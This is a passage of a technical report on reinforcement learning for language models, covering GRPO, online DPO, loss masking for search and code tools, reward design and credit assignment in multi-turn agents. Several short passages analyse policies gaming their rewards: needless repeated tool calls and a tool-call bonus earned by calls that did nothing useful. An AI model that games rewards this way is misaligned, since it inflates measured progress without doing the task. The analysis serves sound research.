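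Chaudhry also tried two rewards that ignored correctness, with one run each. Rewarding the model for stating an answer in the requested form raised accuracy on randomly sampled responses from 42.5% to 60.3%, but lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 63.7% when the model always chose its most likely token. This supports the suspicion that gains on easy benchmarks can come partly from formatting. A random reward lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 47.7% when the model always chose its most likely token. Samineni and colleagues cite successes with random rewards as a sign that advantage estimates aren't essential, but the random reward didn't succeed on this task.

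### Why fresh samples help

Samineni and colleagues attribute the value of reinforcement learning to on-policy exploration and filtering by outcome. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) examines the value of reinforcement learning when the training data are human preferences. A reward model trained on comparisons can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and sampling from the policy adds none. Training the policy directly on the comparisons, as DPO does, should therefore work at least as well as reinforcement learning with the reward model.

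The paper proves that both routes lead to the same policies if reward models and policies can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. With a KL penalty, the proof also requires the policy class to contain the best policies for the data.

In practice they didn't. The experiment trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO's loss for both routes. For the online route, the policy wrote 25 new summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, summaries from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with ordinary DPO beat human-written ones 49.7% of the time. Online DPO, from the same starting model and with the same number of gradient steps, reached 56.1%. With 2.8 billion parameters, the figures were 54.9% for ordinary DPO and 60.8% for online DPO.

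*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* considers six explanations. Its experiments count against five of them as the whole story, without ruling them out completely:

- fresh samples are valuable in themselves;
- ordinary DPO doesn't keep the policy close enough to the reference;
- online training is easier to optimise;
- reward models can learn from a wider range of data than policies can;
- reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses.

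The paper's preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the comparisons are enough to find a good, simple reward model. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies, which takes more data. In theory, restricting DPO to the same smaller set would give the same result, but the only practical way the paper identifies to do this is to train a reward model first.

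Several results fit this account. Larger reward models were no better at picking the best of several summaries, which suggests the judging task is fairly simple. The advantage of online training also shrank in two tests where judging should not have been much easier than writing. In the first, which used two-word summaries, online DPO won 23.2% of comparisons and ordinary DPO 21.9%. The second replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures a summary's overlap with a human-written one that the model isn't given. Ordinary DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO 0.352. However, a reward model that isn't given the reference may predict this score badly, which would also explain why online DPO did no better.

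According to the paper, similar arguments should apply to answer checkers. Comparing a number with the correct one is much easier than solving the problem, but this doesn't save any data for learning the checker, because developers write it themselves. The remaining benefit is that the checker can pick out worked solutions from the model's own attempts, whereas a list of final answers contains no worked solutions.

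### How far the equivalence extends

GRPO and filtered fine-tuning are equivalent only when the samples are fresh, the reward is 1 or 0 at the end, and the whole response gets one weight. When these conditions hold, a developer can reasonably choose filtered fine-tuning because it is simpler. The equivalence doesn't show that fine-tuning on a fixed set of correct answers will work as well, or that a critic wouldn't help.

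Samineni and colleagues also infer that current methods may only refine abilities the model already has. The algebra can't prove this, since the same policy gradient could reinforce a solution that the starting model finds only once in a million attempts. Chaudhry's data offer limited support. Given 64 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 98.0% of 100 test problems and the GRPO models solved 95.7 to 96.7%, but the starting model's high score left almost no room to detect new abilities.

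The conference version of *RL in Name Only?* adds that reinforcement learning "writ large can be a great tool" and directs its criticism at the current formulation. One of the two features it criticises is that the state contains only the model's own past actions, which is no longer true once a search engine or an interpreter adds text to the response.

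## A response that calls a search engine or a code interpreter

A policy that calls a search engine needs the search results before it can choose how to continue, so its whole response can't be treated as a single action chosen in advance, as it could be if the policy only generated text.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia while answering questions. As with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, training used no supervised examples. Instead, the prompt explained how to write a query and an answer.

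### One question and three searches

One test question asks for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. The trained policy writes that it needs to identify the singer, then writes the query "Curious fragrance information" between a pair of search tags. When it writes the closing tag, the program stops generation, sends the query to the search engine and inserts the results into the context between two other tags. Generation then resumes.

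The results identify the singer as Britney Spears. The policy searches for her birthplace, finds McComb, Mississippi, and searches a third time to check the town's location. It then writes its answer between answer tags. A checker compares the answer with the reference and returns 1 because they match. A model trained on the same questions without a search engine incorrectly identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered Houston.

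| Part | Search-R1 |
|---|---|
| State | the question and all text so far, including search results |
| Action | the next token |
| Transition | appends the token and, after a closing search tag, the results |
| Horizon | a token limit, and a limit of four stretches of writing |
| Reward | 1 at the end if the answer exactly matches the reference, otherwise 0 |

Each stretch of writing should end in a search or an answer. If it contains neither, the program inserts a sentence telling the policy to rethink, and the attempt still counts towards the limit of four.

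### Deriving the loss mask

The inserted text is called an observation. Let $m_t = 1$ if the policy sampled token $y_t$ and $m_t = 0$ if the program inserted it. Let $o_k$ be the $k$-th observation and $h_k$ the text before it. The probability of a trajectory then has two kinds of factor:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \rho_0(x)\prod_{t:\,m_t=1}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\prod_{k}P(o_k\mid h_k).$$

The search engine's factors $P(o_k\mid h_k)$ are transition probabilities. They don't depend on $\theta$, so they disappear from the gradient of the logarithm, as in the general derivation at the start of the report. With a baseline $b$, what remains is

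$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb E\Bigl[(R-b)\sum_t m_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Bigr].$$

The factor $m_t$ is the loss mask. It is part of the correct gradient, so it would be needed even if training were stable without it.

Suppose the policy generates 120 tokens, the program inserts 400 tokens of search results, and the policy generates 60 more. The update has terms only for the 180 tokens the policy generated, or 31% of the 580. The inserted tokens still affect the update because the last 60 tokens depend on them, so training can improve how the policy uses search results. It can also improve the queries, since a query that leads to a right answer receives a positive weight.

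Without the mask, the update would include 400 more terms of the form $(R-b)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. When the answer is right, these terms would train the policy to write text like the search results, and when it is wrong, to avoid such text. Neither would make the search engine more likely to return a useful page. The terms don't average to zero as a baseline term does, because that result requires the policy to have sampled the tokens.

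Jin and colleagues also mask the search results in the KL penalty, where the search engine's factors cancel because they are the same under the policy and the reference policy. They divide the loss by the number of tokens the policy wrote, 180 in the example. Dividing by all 580 tokens would make the size of the update depend on how much text the search engine returned.

Observation tokens shouldn't count as time steps in generalised advantage estimation either. At $\lambda = 0.95$, counting 400 of them would multiply the weight of later changes in the value estimate by about $10^{-9}$, so the search query would get almost no credit for the answer. Search-R1 avoids this problem by setting $\lambda$ to 1.

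*R1-Searcher* (2025) and *R-Search* (2025) also mask retrieved documents, but *R-Search* trains on the evidence that the policy writes after reading them. This evidence may repeat a document's wording, but its tokens are still actions because the policy sampled them.

### Training with and without the mask

Jin and colleagues trained two base models with PPO, with and without the mask. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference on seven sets of questions.

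| Model and training | NQ | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | Musique | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mask | 48.0 | 63.8 | 45.7 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 | 43.1 |
| 7B, no mask | 38.8 | 56.7 | 39.1 | 32.5 | 32.1 | 10.8 | 30.4 | 34.3 |
| 3B, mask | 40.6 | 58.7 | 43.5 | 28.4 | 27.3 | 4.9 | 8.8 | 30.3 |
| 3B, no mask | 34.6 | 48.4 | 36.5 | 24.1 | 24.4 | 5.3 | 10.4 | 26.2 |

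The mask raised the average by 8.8 points for the larger model and 4.1 for the smaller one. The smaller model did slightly better without the mask on Musique and Bamboogle, although the paper calls the improvement consistent. Both differences are tiny, and the one on Bamboogle, which has 125 questions, amounts to two answers.

An untrained model given the search results for the original question scored 30.4% with 7 billion parameters and 27.0% with 3 billion, so the smaller trained model beat this simple method only with the mask. Removing the mask also changes the number the loss is divided by, so the experiment doesn't isolate the harm done by the extra terms.

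### A code interpreter

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of trajectory for mathematics with a Python interpreter. Generation pauses when the policy closes a block of code. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, executes the code, and the training program inserts the output or error message. The loss mask excludes this text from the loss. The reward is +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, with nothing extra for code that runs.

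Training began with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces in which code replaced some manual calculation, followed by 400 steps of PPO. The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on AIME competition problems.

| Training | Interpreter | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 26.7% | not reported |
| Fine-tuning on text traces, then RL | no | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Fine-tuning on code traces | yes | 40.9% | 34.5% |
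| Fine-tuning on code traces, then RL | yes | 67.0% | 49.3% |

Access to the interpreter doesn't explain the whole gain, since the model in the third row had it too. Reinforcement learning added 26 points on the 2024 problems. The text-only run took more than twice as many steps and still scored far lower.

The average response shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, while the code in it became nearly five times as long. By the end, about 98% of responses contained code. The policy also learned to recover from errors. In one response, its code called a function it hadn't defined. After receiving the error message, the policy wrote a new version that included the function. Feng and colleagues report that the fine-tuning data contained no explicit examples of such corrections.

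### Results that change

A tool call, unlike appending a token, may have several outcomes. Suppose a policy has a 0.4 chance of answering correctly when it finishes a search query. Half the time the search engine returns a helpful page, which raises the chance to 0.7, and otherwise the chance falls to 0.1. A method that credits each action with the next change in value would give the tag that closes the query +0.3 or −0.3, although the search engine caused the difference. This credit averages to zero over many searches, but it adds noise.

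A fixed copy of Wikipedia avoids most of this, because the same query returns the same passages. Live search results can change. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with live web search. When every attempt at a question fails, the method replaces one with the latest successful attempt from an earlier round. That attempt may contain results the search engine would no longer return. Importance ratios can correct for changes in the policy but not in the search engine, because the search engine's probabilities are unknown.

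The policy can't observe the engine's index either, so the process is only partially observable. Partial observability matters more for agents that change a hidden environment over many turns.

### A limit on calls

A limit on tool calls gives the process a second horizon besides the token limit. Singh and colleagues allow 32 tool steps, while Search-R1 allows four stretches of writing. The response to the question about Curious used all four, three for searches and one for the answer. If it had searched a fourth time, it would have had no stretch left for the answer and would have earned zero.

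The text still works as the state, because subtracting the number of searches in it from the limit gives the number remaining. However, Search-R1's prompt explicitly allows unlimited searches, so the policy can learn the actual limit only from the rewards.

### Time-outs and errors

A tool can also fail. *VERLTOOL* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training framework whose example Python tool has a default time limit of 60 seconds and returns error messages along with normal output. Returning the error as an observation lets the policy try again, as in ReTool. If the failure ends the episode instead, the designer has to choose a reward.

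A reward of zero is reasonable if the policy's own code caused the failure, for example through an endless loop. If a server went down at random, a zero adds noise but doesn't favour one action over another. Leaving failed trajectories out of the update removes that noise, but it also prevents the policy from learning from failures it could have avoided.

For example, suppose one way of writing code times out in 5% of attempts and gives a right answer in 60% of the rest, while another times out in 30% of attempts and gives a right answer in 70% of the rest. The first succeeds in 57% of all attempts and the second in 49%. If training ignores time-outs, it favours the second method because 70% is higher than 60%, even though that method succeeds less often overall.

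### Converting text back into tokens

The policy reads and writes tokens, but tools exchange text with the training program. If the program joins the text and tokenises it again, the tokens may differ from those in the rollout.

Jiang and colleagues give an example with the Qwen2.5 tokeniser. The policy's code ends with ">", token 29, and the tool's output begins with a line break, token 198. If the program tokenises the code and output together, these two characters become a single token, 397. The loss mask has no correct value for this token, because half of it came from the policy and half from the tool. The policy never sampled it, and training would condition every later token on a state that didn't occur in the rollout.

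The same error can happen in text the policy wrote itself. Suppose the policy wrote a word as two tokens with a combined probability of 0.02, but the tokeniser encodes that word as one token, to which the policy assigns a probability of 0.6. The importance ratio for the word would be 30 even if the policy hadn't changed.

To prevent the error at the boundary, Jiang and colleagues tokenise each observation separately and append its tokens to the existing list. Keeping the policy's original tokens also prevents the error in the text the policy generated.

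### Rewards for answers and format

Search-R1 shows that rewarding only the final answer can teach a policy to search. The 7-billion-parameter model made more searches as training progressed, although the reward had no term for searching. With the mask, its average score was 43.1%, compared with 27.6% for the same base model trained by reinforcement learning without search. Because the reward requires an exact match, "McComb" without "Mississippi" would have earned zero in the earlier example.

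Jin and colleagues left out a format reward because the model already followed the format well. Singh and colleagues include one in their basic reward:

$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.9\,R_{\text{answer}}.$$

The format score depends on whether the reasoning, tool calls and results are in the right tags, and a language model judges the answer. A wrong answer in the right format scores 0.1, so a model early in training has something to learn from before it can answer any questions correctly.

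A small reward term can have a large effect under GRPO. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) weights the answer by 0.8 and the format by 0.2. Failing to search lowers the format score by 0.1, and so lowers the total reward by only 0.02. Suppose all eight responses to a question are wrong but otherwise well formatted, and four include a search. Their rewards are 0.20 with a search and 0.18 without. GRPO subtracts the mean of 0.19 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers were right and half wrong. On questions the policy can't solve, the small penalty therefore becomes a strong incentive to search at least once, whether or not searching helps.

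### Bonuses for calling tools

A policy may stop using a tool before learning to use it well. Jiang and colleagues report that a model trained on visual questions stopped calling its image tools within a few steps unless a more complex reward encouraged their use. Accuracy on one benchmark was 82.7% with that reward and 78.8% with the accuracy reward.

A decline in tool use isn't always a problem. In one database task, the policy learned to answer most simple questions without running its queries first. If every call earned a bonus of 0.05, the best policy would make needless calls up to the limit unless each one lowered its chance of a right answer by at least 5 percentage points.

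Repeated calls can also appear without a bonus. Singh and colleagues describe training in which the reward depended only on correctness. The policy improved at first but later made more and more identical calls. They call this reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the intended task). But the training reward fell along with accuracy on held-out questions, so unstable training is a better explanation.

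Their remedy uses a language model to label each call as new or redundant. Right answers lose reward for redundant calls, and wrong answers gain some reward for new searches and page visits. When the format is correct, right answers receive a reward of 0.6 to 1.1 and wrong answers receive at most 0.5.

| Reward in second stage | SimpleQA | FRAMES | WebWalker | Seal0 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
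| Format and answer | 88.2 | 58.2 | 43.2 | 21.6 | 5,500 |
| With labels for each call | 90.0 | 64.8 | 50.0 | 22.5 | 14,500 |

Accuracy rose on all four benchmarks, but the responses were more than twice as long. A less accurate policy can also have a higher expected reward, even though a wrong answer never earns more than a right one. A policy that is right 40% of the time after a single search has an expected reward of about 0.52. A policy that is right 30% of the time, but makes enough new calls to earn the maximum for its wrong answers, has an expected reward of 0.68.

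### A reward for each call

*ResT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each call by how well its tool name, parameter names and parameter values match those of a reference call. For example, the reference might ask a weather tool for the temperature in Paris in Celsius. A call that differs only in asking for Fahrenheit gets one point for the tool, one for the parameter names and one of the two points for the values, for a score of 3/4.

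This reward arrives sooner than one for the final answer, but it penalises any call that differs from the reference, even one that would work as well. Lin and colleagues also change the decision process by splitting recorded conversations into single steps and giving the policy the recorded history before each one. An episode therefore ends after one step, and the policy never acts on the results of its own earlier mistakes.

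ResT also gives different weights to format tags, tool names, parameters and reasoning. Early in training it favours the parts where the policy's choices are more predictable, because their gradients tend to be less noisy, and later it increases the weight on reasoning. Unequal weights generally change the direction of the gradient estimate, although ResT says the estimate remains unbiased. In the two-token example from the start of the report, the gradients for the two right choices were 0.12 and 0.15. Weights of 0.5 and 1.5 would change them to 0.06 and 0.225.

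On multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 16.0% with ResT and 14.5% with GRPO. The 1.5-point difference is too small for this test alone to give much confidence in ResT.

### Learning from examples of tool use

Reinforcement learning can't improve tool calls that the policy never makes, so developers often start with supervised fine-tuning on examples of tool use. To reproduce the ReTool method, *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) used 2,000 annotated mathematics examples from ReTool's developers for this stage.

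Lin and colleagues tested whether this stage helps on the same BFCL tasks. All the training used about 4,000 examples.

| Training | Qwen3, 1.7B | Qwen3, 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 48.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.3% | 43.0% |
| GRPO | 14.5% | 41.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 14.9% | 40.4% |

The examples helped the weaker model, but each of these methods made the stronger one worse. It may already have learned better habits than the examples taught, or training on single steps may have hurt its performance in longer conversations. Giving more weight to the tool-call tokens during fine-tuning kept the larger model at 48.3%, so the damage may have come mainly from imitating the rest of the text.

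Ye and colleagues put the examples in the prompt instead. Training starts with three worked examples before each question, continues with two and finishes with none. The examples change the initial state, but GRPO trains only on the policy's own attempts, not on the example tokens, and masks search results as usual.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 49.1% on five question sets, compared with 38.2% for Search-R1. Some of the gain may come from better search. Ye and colleagues describe using live Google results, but the Search-R1 scores are the same as those in Jin and colleagues' paper, which used the 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

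Their comparison with ReTool has a similar problem. It lists ReTool's AIME scores of 67.0% and 49.3% as those of an 8-billion-parameter model, but Feng and colleagues reported them for a 32-billion-parameter model. The new method's scores of 64.1% and 51.7% show that a smaller model can do well without supervised fine-tuning on tool use, but they don't show which training method is better.

Accuracy depended heavily on the schedule for removing the examples. Ye and colleagues added a stage with one example between the stages with two and none, and accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 75.4% to 20.8%. The resulting policy finished more than 80% of questions within two search turns, and they suggest that the extra stage taught it to stop too early.

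## An agent that acts over many turns

Searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia adds text to the policy's context but doesn't change the copy. An agent that edits files, plays a game or operates a desktop changes something outside its context, and the text or images it receives show only part of the result.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) trains Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on text adventure games generated by TextWorld, household chores in the text simulation ALFWorld, and programming tasks from real software projects, collected in SWE-Gym. *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to operate a desktop computer. At each step, the model clicks or types on the screen, or calls a text tool that does the job directly, for example by setting the value of a spreadsheet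 cell.

### A hidden state and a visible history

In one TextWorld game, the player has to take a keycard from a case, unlock a chest with it, open the chest and take out a calendar. The calendar is in the chest from the start, but the first description mentions only a locked chest.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes such a task. It adds two parts to an ordinary MDP: a set of possible observations $\Omega$, and a rule $O$ that gives the observation the agent receives in each state. The full tuple is $(\mathcal S, \mathcal A, P, R, \Omega, O, \gamma)$. The policy can't condition on the hidden state $s_k$ at turn $k$, so it conditions on the history, which contains the task $x$ and everything the agent has read and written:

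$$h_k = (x, o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_k).$$

The history can replace the hidden state because it determines how likely each hidden state is. These probabilities, $P(s\mid h_k)$, are the agent's belief. They are enough to predict the next observation:

$$P(o_{k+1}\mid h_k,a_k) = \sum_{s} P(s\mid h_k)\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a_k)\,O(o_{k+1}\mid s').$$

The expected reward is an average over the same belief. Histories are therefore the states of an ordinary MDP, and the policy gradient from the start of the report still applies. This gradient does not contain the environment's probabilities, which is why Wang and Ammanabrolu mask observations in the loss.

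The latest observation isn't enough for an agent to choose the best action. Suppose a key is in the kitchen or the garden with equal probability, and the agent may leave the hallway twice to look for it. An agent that remembers its first search always finds the key. An agent that reads only the current description sees the same hallway both times, so its best policy is to pick a room at random for each search, which finds the key with probability 75%.

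Wolfe's *Agentic RL* defines the state as the text context together with the external environment. The policy receives only the context. During training, each attempt needs its own copy of the environment, because otherwise one attempt's changes to a file would alter another attempt's state.

### Tokens, turns and episodes

Such a task has three units of time, from shortest to longest: tokens, turns and episodes. A turn is everything the policy writes before the environment responds, such as "open type J chest" or a page of reasoning followed by a mouse click. An episode is a whole attempt.

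Let $r_k$ be the reward for turn $k$, and let $N_k$ be the number of tokens the policy has written before the last token of that turn. The objectives on the three clocks are

$$J_{\text{token}} = \mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_k \gamma^{N_k} r_k\Bigr],\qquad J_{\text{turn}} = \mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_k \gamma^{k} r_k\Bigr],\qquad J_{\text{episode}} = \mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_k r_k\Bigr].$$

With $\gamma = 1$, discounting per turn and discounting per token give the same return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at the end of ten turns of 200 tokens each is discounted to 0.91 per turn, but to about $2\times10^{-9}$ per token. A discount factor is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states whether it applies per turn or per token.

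The choice of time step also affects how finely training can assign credit. A turn-level advantage gives every token in the turn the same weight. The table uses the limits from Fan and colleagues' training, which were 50 steps and 8,192 new tokens per step.

| Clock | State | Action | Horizon | Weight on a token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | history and the current turn so far | one token | 409,600 | its own advantage |
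| Turn | history | everything written in the turn | 50 | the turn's advantage |
| Episode | the task | the whole attempt | 1 | the attempt's advantage |

The last row describes a way of scoring attempts, not a choice the policy could make in advance.

The number of turns allowed affects what the policy can learn. On TextWorld games that take four steps to solve, Wang and Ammanabrolu's 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded in 55% of games with a limit of 6 steps, 73% with 8, 80% with 12 and 88% with 16. The gain of 15 percentage points from 8 to 16 steps is large, although they describe the gains beyond 8 steps as marginal. Some of the gain comes from having more steps during testing, since the untrained model's score also rose from 5% to 17%. On SWE-Gym, training with a limit of 10 tool calls left the score at 3%, while a limit of 40 calls, with twice as much room for text, raised it to 22%.

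### Horizon 1 and horizon above 1

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 500 works, distinguishes ordinary training, which has a horizon of 1, from agentic training, which has a longer horizon.

| | Single response, $T = 1$ | Agent, $T > 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| State | the prompt | a changing world state, seen through observations |
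| Action | a text | a text, or an operation such as a tool call |
| Transition | always to the end of the episode | to a next state that may be random |
| Reward | one score for the response | a task reward, possibly with rewards for single steps |
| Objective | expected score | expected discounted sum of rewards |

The survey calls the left-hand process "degenerate". This is consistent with the token-level account, in which a single response can involve tens of thousands of actions, because the survey counts each turn as one action. A DeepSeek-R1-Zero trace has a horizon of up to 65,536 when counted in tokens and 1 when counted in turns. No outside information arrives between its tokens, so merging them into one action doesn't change the objective. Two turns of a game can't be merged this way, because the second depends on an observation that didn't exist when the policy wrote the first.

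Some details in the right-hand column are too restrictive. The survey requires $\gamma$ to be below 1 for agents, although Wang and Ammanabrolu got their best results with $\gamma = 1$. The survey also has the agent choose its action from the current observation, so, like the forgetful agent in the hallway, it could not use what it had observed earlier.

### Where a turn's reward goes

The game responds only to complete commands, so Wang and Ammanabrolu attach each turn's reward to the token that ends the turn and give every other token zero reward. They train with PPO, and the critic's estimates extend across turns, so a reward for opening the chest can reinforce the earlier turn in which the agent took the keycard.

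In these experiments, the discount factor $\gamma$ applies at every token. In one pair of runs with otherwise equal settings, the agent won 78% of test games with $\gamma = 1$ and 66% with $\gamma = 0.99$. If each command takes about ten tokens, a reward of 1 at the end of a four-turn game is worth 0.68 at the first token with $\gamma = 0.99$, compared with 0.97 if the discount applied once per turn.

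The critic appears to matter more here than it did for short completions. The table gives the percentage of games won after training with PPO and with two methods that have no critic.

| Solution length, model | Untrained | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, 1.5B | 15 | 88 | 51 | 18 |
| 8 steps, 1.5B | 1 | 59 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 steps, 7B | 65 | 98 | 97 | 79 |
| 8 steps, 7B | 28 | 72 | 47 | 36 |

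PPO's lead over RLOO almost vanishes when the larger model plays the easier games. The paper ends by recommending PPO and GRPO over RLOO, but GRPO did worse than RLOO in three of these four comparisons.

Wang and Ammanabrolu compared terminal rewards with more frequent ones on another set of TextWorld games. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model won 29% of these games.

| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
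|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (completion only) | 41 | 35 |
| 2.89 | 29 | 55 |
| 1.17 | 58 | 55 |

Frequent rewards helped both methods, but with the middle setting PPO did no better than the untrained model. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that the best density depends on the algorithm. They also warn that poorly designed intermediate rewards can misguide the agent. Rewards for turns, like rewards for steps of a reasoning trace, can change which policy is optimal.

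On SWE-Gym, training with a reward of 1 only for passing every test raised the score from 4% to just 4.2%, while a reward equal to the share of tests passed raised it to 22%. The first reward did worse partly because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, which happens in about 85% of groups of four at a success rate of 4%. The comparison also favours the second reward, because the reported score is itself the share of tests passed. With only 25 test tasks, the size of the gap is uncertain.

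Rewards from tests written by a language model were less useful, raising the score to 7.2% with a specialised 8-billion-parameter model and 9.3% with GPT-4.1. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) get a finer score from a judging model by averaging 20 possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each, instead of taking the most likely grade. Using this score as a dense reward made training about 1.8 times as sample-efficient on robot control and about 1.1 times on mathematics problems. They didn't test it as a training reward for software agents.

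### One score for fifty steps

Fan and colleagues' agent starts from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that reads images and reasons before it acts. They tested it on 309 desktop tasks. Text tools could help with 230 of them, but before they trained it, the model called a tool in only 55 tasks. It never called one in the 17 tasks that used the video player VLC, although tools applied to 16 of them.

Training used GRPO with eight attempts at each of 74 tasks. An attempt with $T$ steps earned

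$$R = \pm 1 - 0.05\,\frac{T}{50} - 0.2\cdot\mathbf 1[T \ge 50],$$

where the first term is +1 for success and −1 for failure. A success after 10 steps earns 0.99, and a failure at the limit earns −1.25. The small terms mainly break ties, so the policy gets essentially one signal of ±1 for up to 50 decisions. Each step then receives the weight

$$\hat A_k = \frac1T\cdot\frac{R-\text{mean}}{\text{std}} + 0.1\, b_k,$$

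where $b_k$ is an optional bonus for calling a tool.

Fan and colleagues compare the factor $1/T$ to the length correction in Dr. GRPO, but Dr. GRPO removed division by length, and this factor restores it at the level of steps. If two of eight attempts succeed, and we ignore the small length terms, each step has a weight of −0.058 in a failure of 10 steps and −0.012 in a failure of 50 steps. The penalties for length and for reaching the limit work against this bias towards slow failures.

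Without the bonus, training raised accuracy on the training tasks but not on others, whatever learning rate, KL penalty or normalisation the researchers tried. They attribute this to the sparse reward and to a starting policy that never uses the harder tools successfully.

The bonus $b_k$ is 1 the first time the agent makes a particular call that runs without error and doesn't merely read data. When Fan and colleagues included the bonus in $R$, normalisation and averaging shrank its effect to about 0.0001 per step. If the bonus is instead added after these operations, it outweighs the task reward, which typically contributes about 0.07. In the failure after 10 steps, a step with a new tool call has a total weight of $-0.058 + 0.1 = +0.042$, so training makes the call more likely even though the attempt failed.

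Within 23 training steps, the agent's use of spreadsheet tools rose from 3% to 33%. It was still 29% when the agent always chose its most likely token. Accuracy on the 48 held-out tasks didn't improve. Nearly all the calls ran without error, but none of 23 find-and-replace calls with search patterns or 16 format conversions did what the task needed. The tool server reported success even when a search pattern matched nothing. The bonus depended on that report, so it rewarded the agent for calling a tool whether or not the call helped. Each setting had only one training run, but the failed calls make this a plausible explanation for the lack of improvement.

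### Comparing attempts that have diverged

GRPO compares attempts that start from the same prompt, which is fair for the first turn. But by the tenth turn, one agent may be looking at the right product while another is stuck in the search results, and GRPO still applies each attempt's single advantage to all its turns. Sampling new continuations from every state would fix this, but it takes too much compute here, as it often does for reasoning traces.

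*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reuses the attempts already sampled. The method, GiGPO, finds environment states that occur more than once within the group of attempts, such as the same web page, and compares the actions taken there by their discounted returns. It adds this step-level advantage to the usual episode-level advantage.

In their example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, one agent picks the wrong item from a results page, goes back, picks the right item and succeeds. Another moves to the next page of results and fails. If the purchase comes one action after picking the right item, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the three choices on the results page compare as follows. Each advantage is the return minus the mean return.

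| Choice on the results page | Discounted return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| right item | 0.90 | +0.36 |
| wrong item, later corrected | 0.73 | +0.19 |
| next page | 0 | −0.54 |

The order is sensible, but the wrong item still gets a positive advantage because that attempt eventually succeeded. Although discounting does harm in the text games, it is needed here to separate the two items, which would both have a return of 1 with $\gamma = 1$.

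Feng and colleagues report gains over GRPO of more than 12% on ALFWorld and 9% on WebShop, with almost no extra computation. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that GiGPO still judges each action by the outcome of one attempt, which may depend on luck after that action.

G2PO treats each distinct observation as a point in a graph and each action as a link between two points. The value of a point is the average return of all visits to it. One part of an action's advantage is the change in value from one point to the next, standardised over all the links. This is the same credit rule as for steps of a reasoning trace, with each turn as an action.

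Suppose eight attempts reach the same page. Four go on to product A, and three of those succeed. The other four go on to product B, and one succeeds. Without discounting, the values are 0.5 for the page, 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. In the attempt that chose A and then failed, comparing its outcome with the average of the eight gives the choice of A a credit of $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$. Using the change in value from the page to A gives +0.25, before standardisation. Wang and colleagues report success rates up to 22.2% higher than GRPO's on ALFWorld and 14.4% higher on WebShop.

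Both methods need states to recur. Two attempts share a full history only until their first difference, so the methods match states by what the agent currently observes. This makes partial observability a problem again. In an ALFWorld task that requires heating an apple, two agents may stand at the same fridge holding the same apple when only one has heated it. The same text describes both situations, although one agent is much closer to success. Including a few recent steps in the observation helps distinguish them but makes exact matches rarer.

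### Dropping part of the history

A full history soon becomes too long. Feng and colleagues note that an ALFWorld episode can exceed 20,000 tokens. Fan and colleagues' agent uses about 2,000 tokens for each screenshot, so 50 screenshots would take 100,000. Developers therefore remove old material or replace it with a summary, which some call compaction.

The policy's input is then a shortened context $c_k = f(h_k)$. The policy gradient still has the right form:

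$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb E\Bigl[(R-b)\sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k\mid c_k)\Bigr].$$

The training program must condition each action on the context the policy had when it acted, not on the full history. If a fixed rule shortens the history, the rule is part of the environment. If the policy summarizes the history itself, the summary's tokens are actions and belong in the sum. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a framework that trains agents to work with a memory of constant size.

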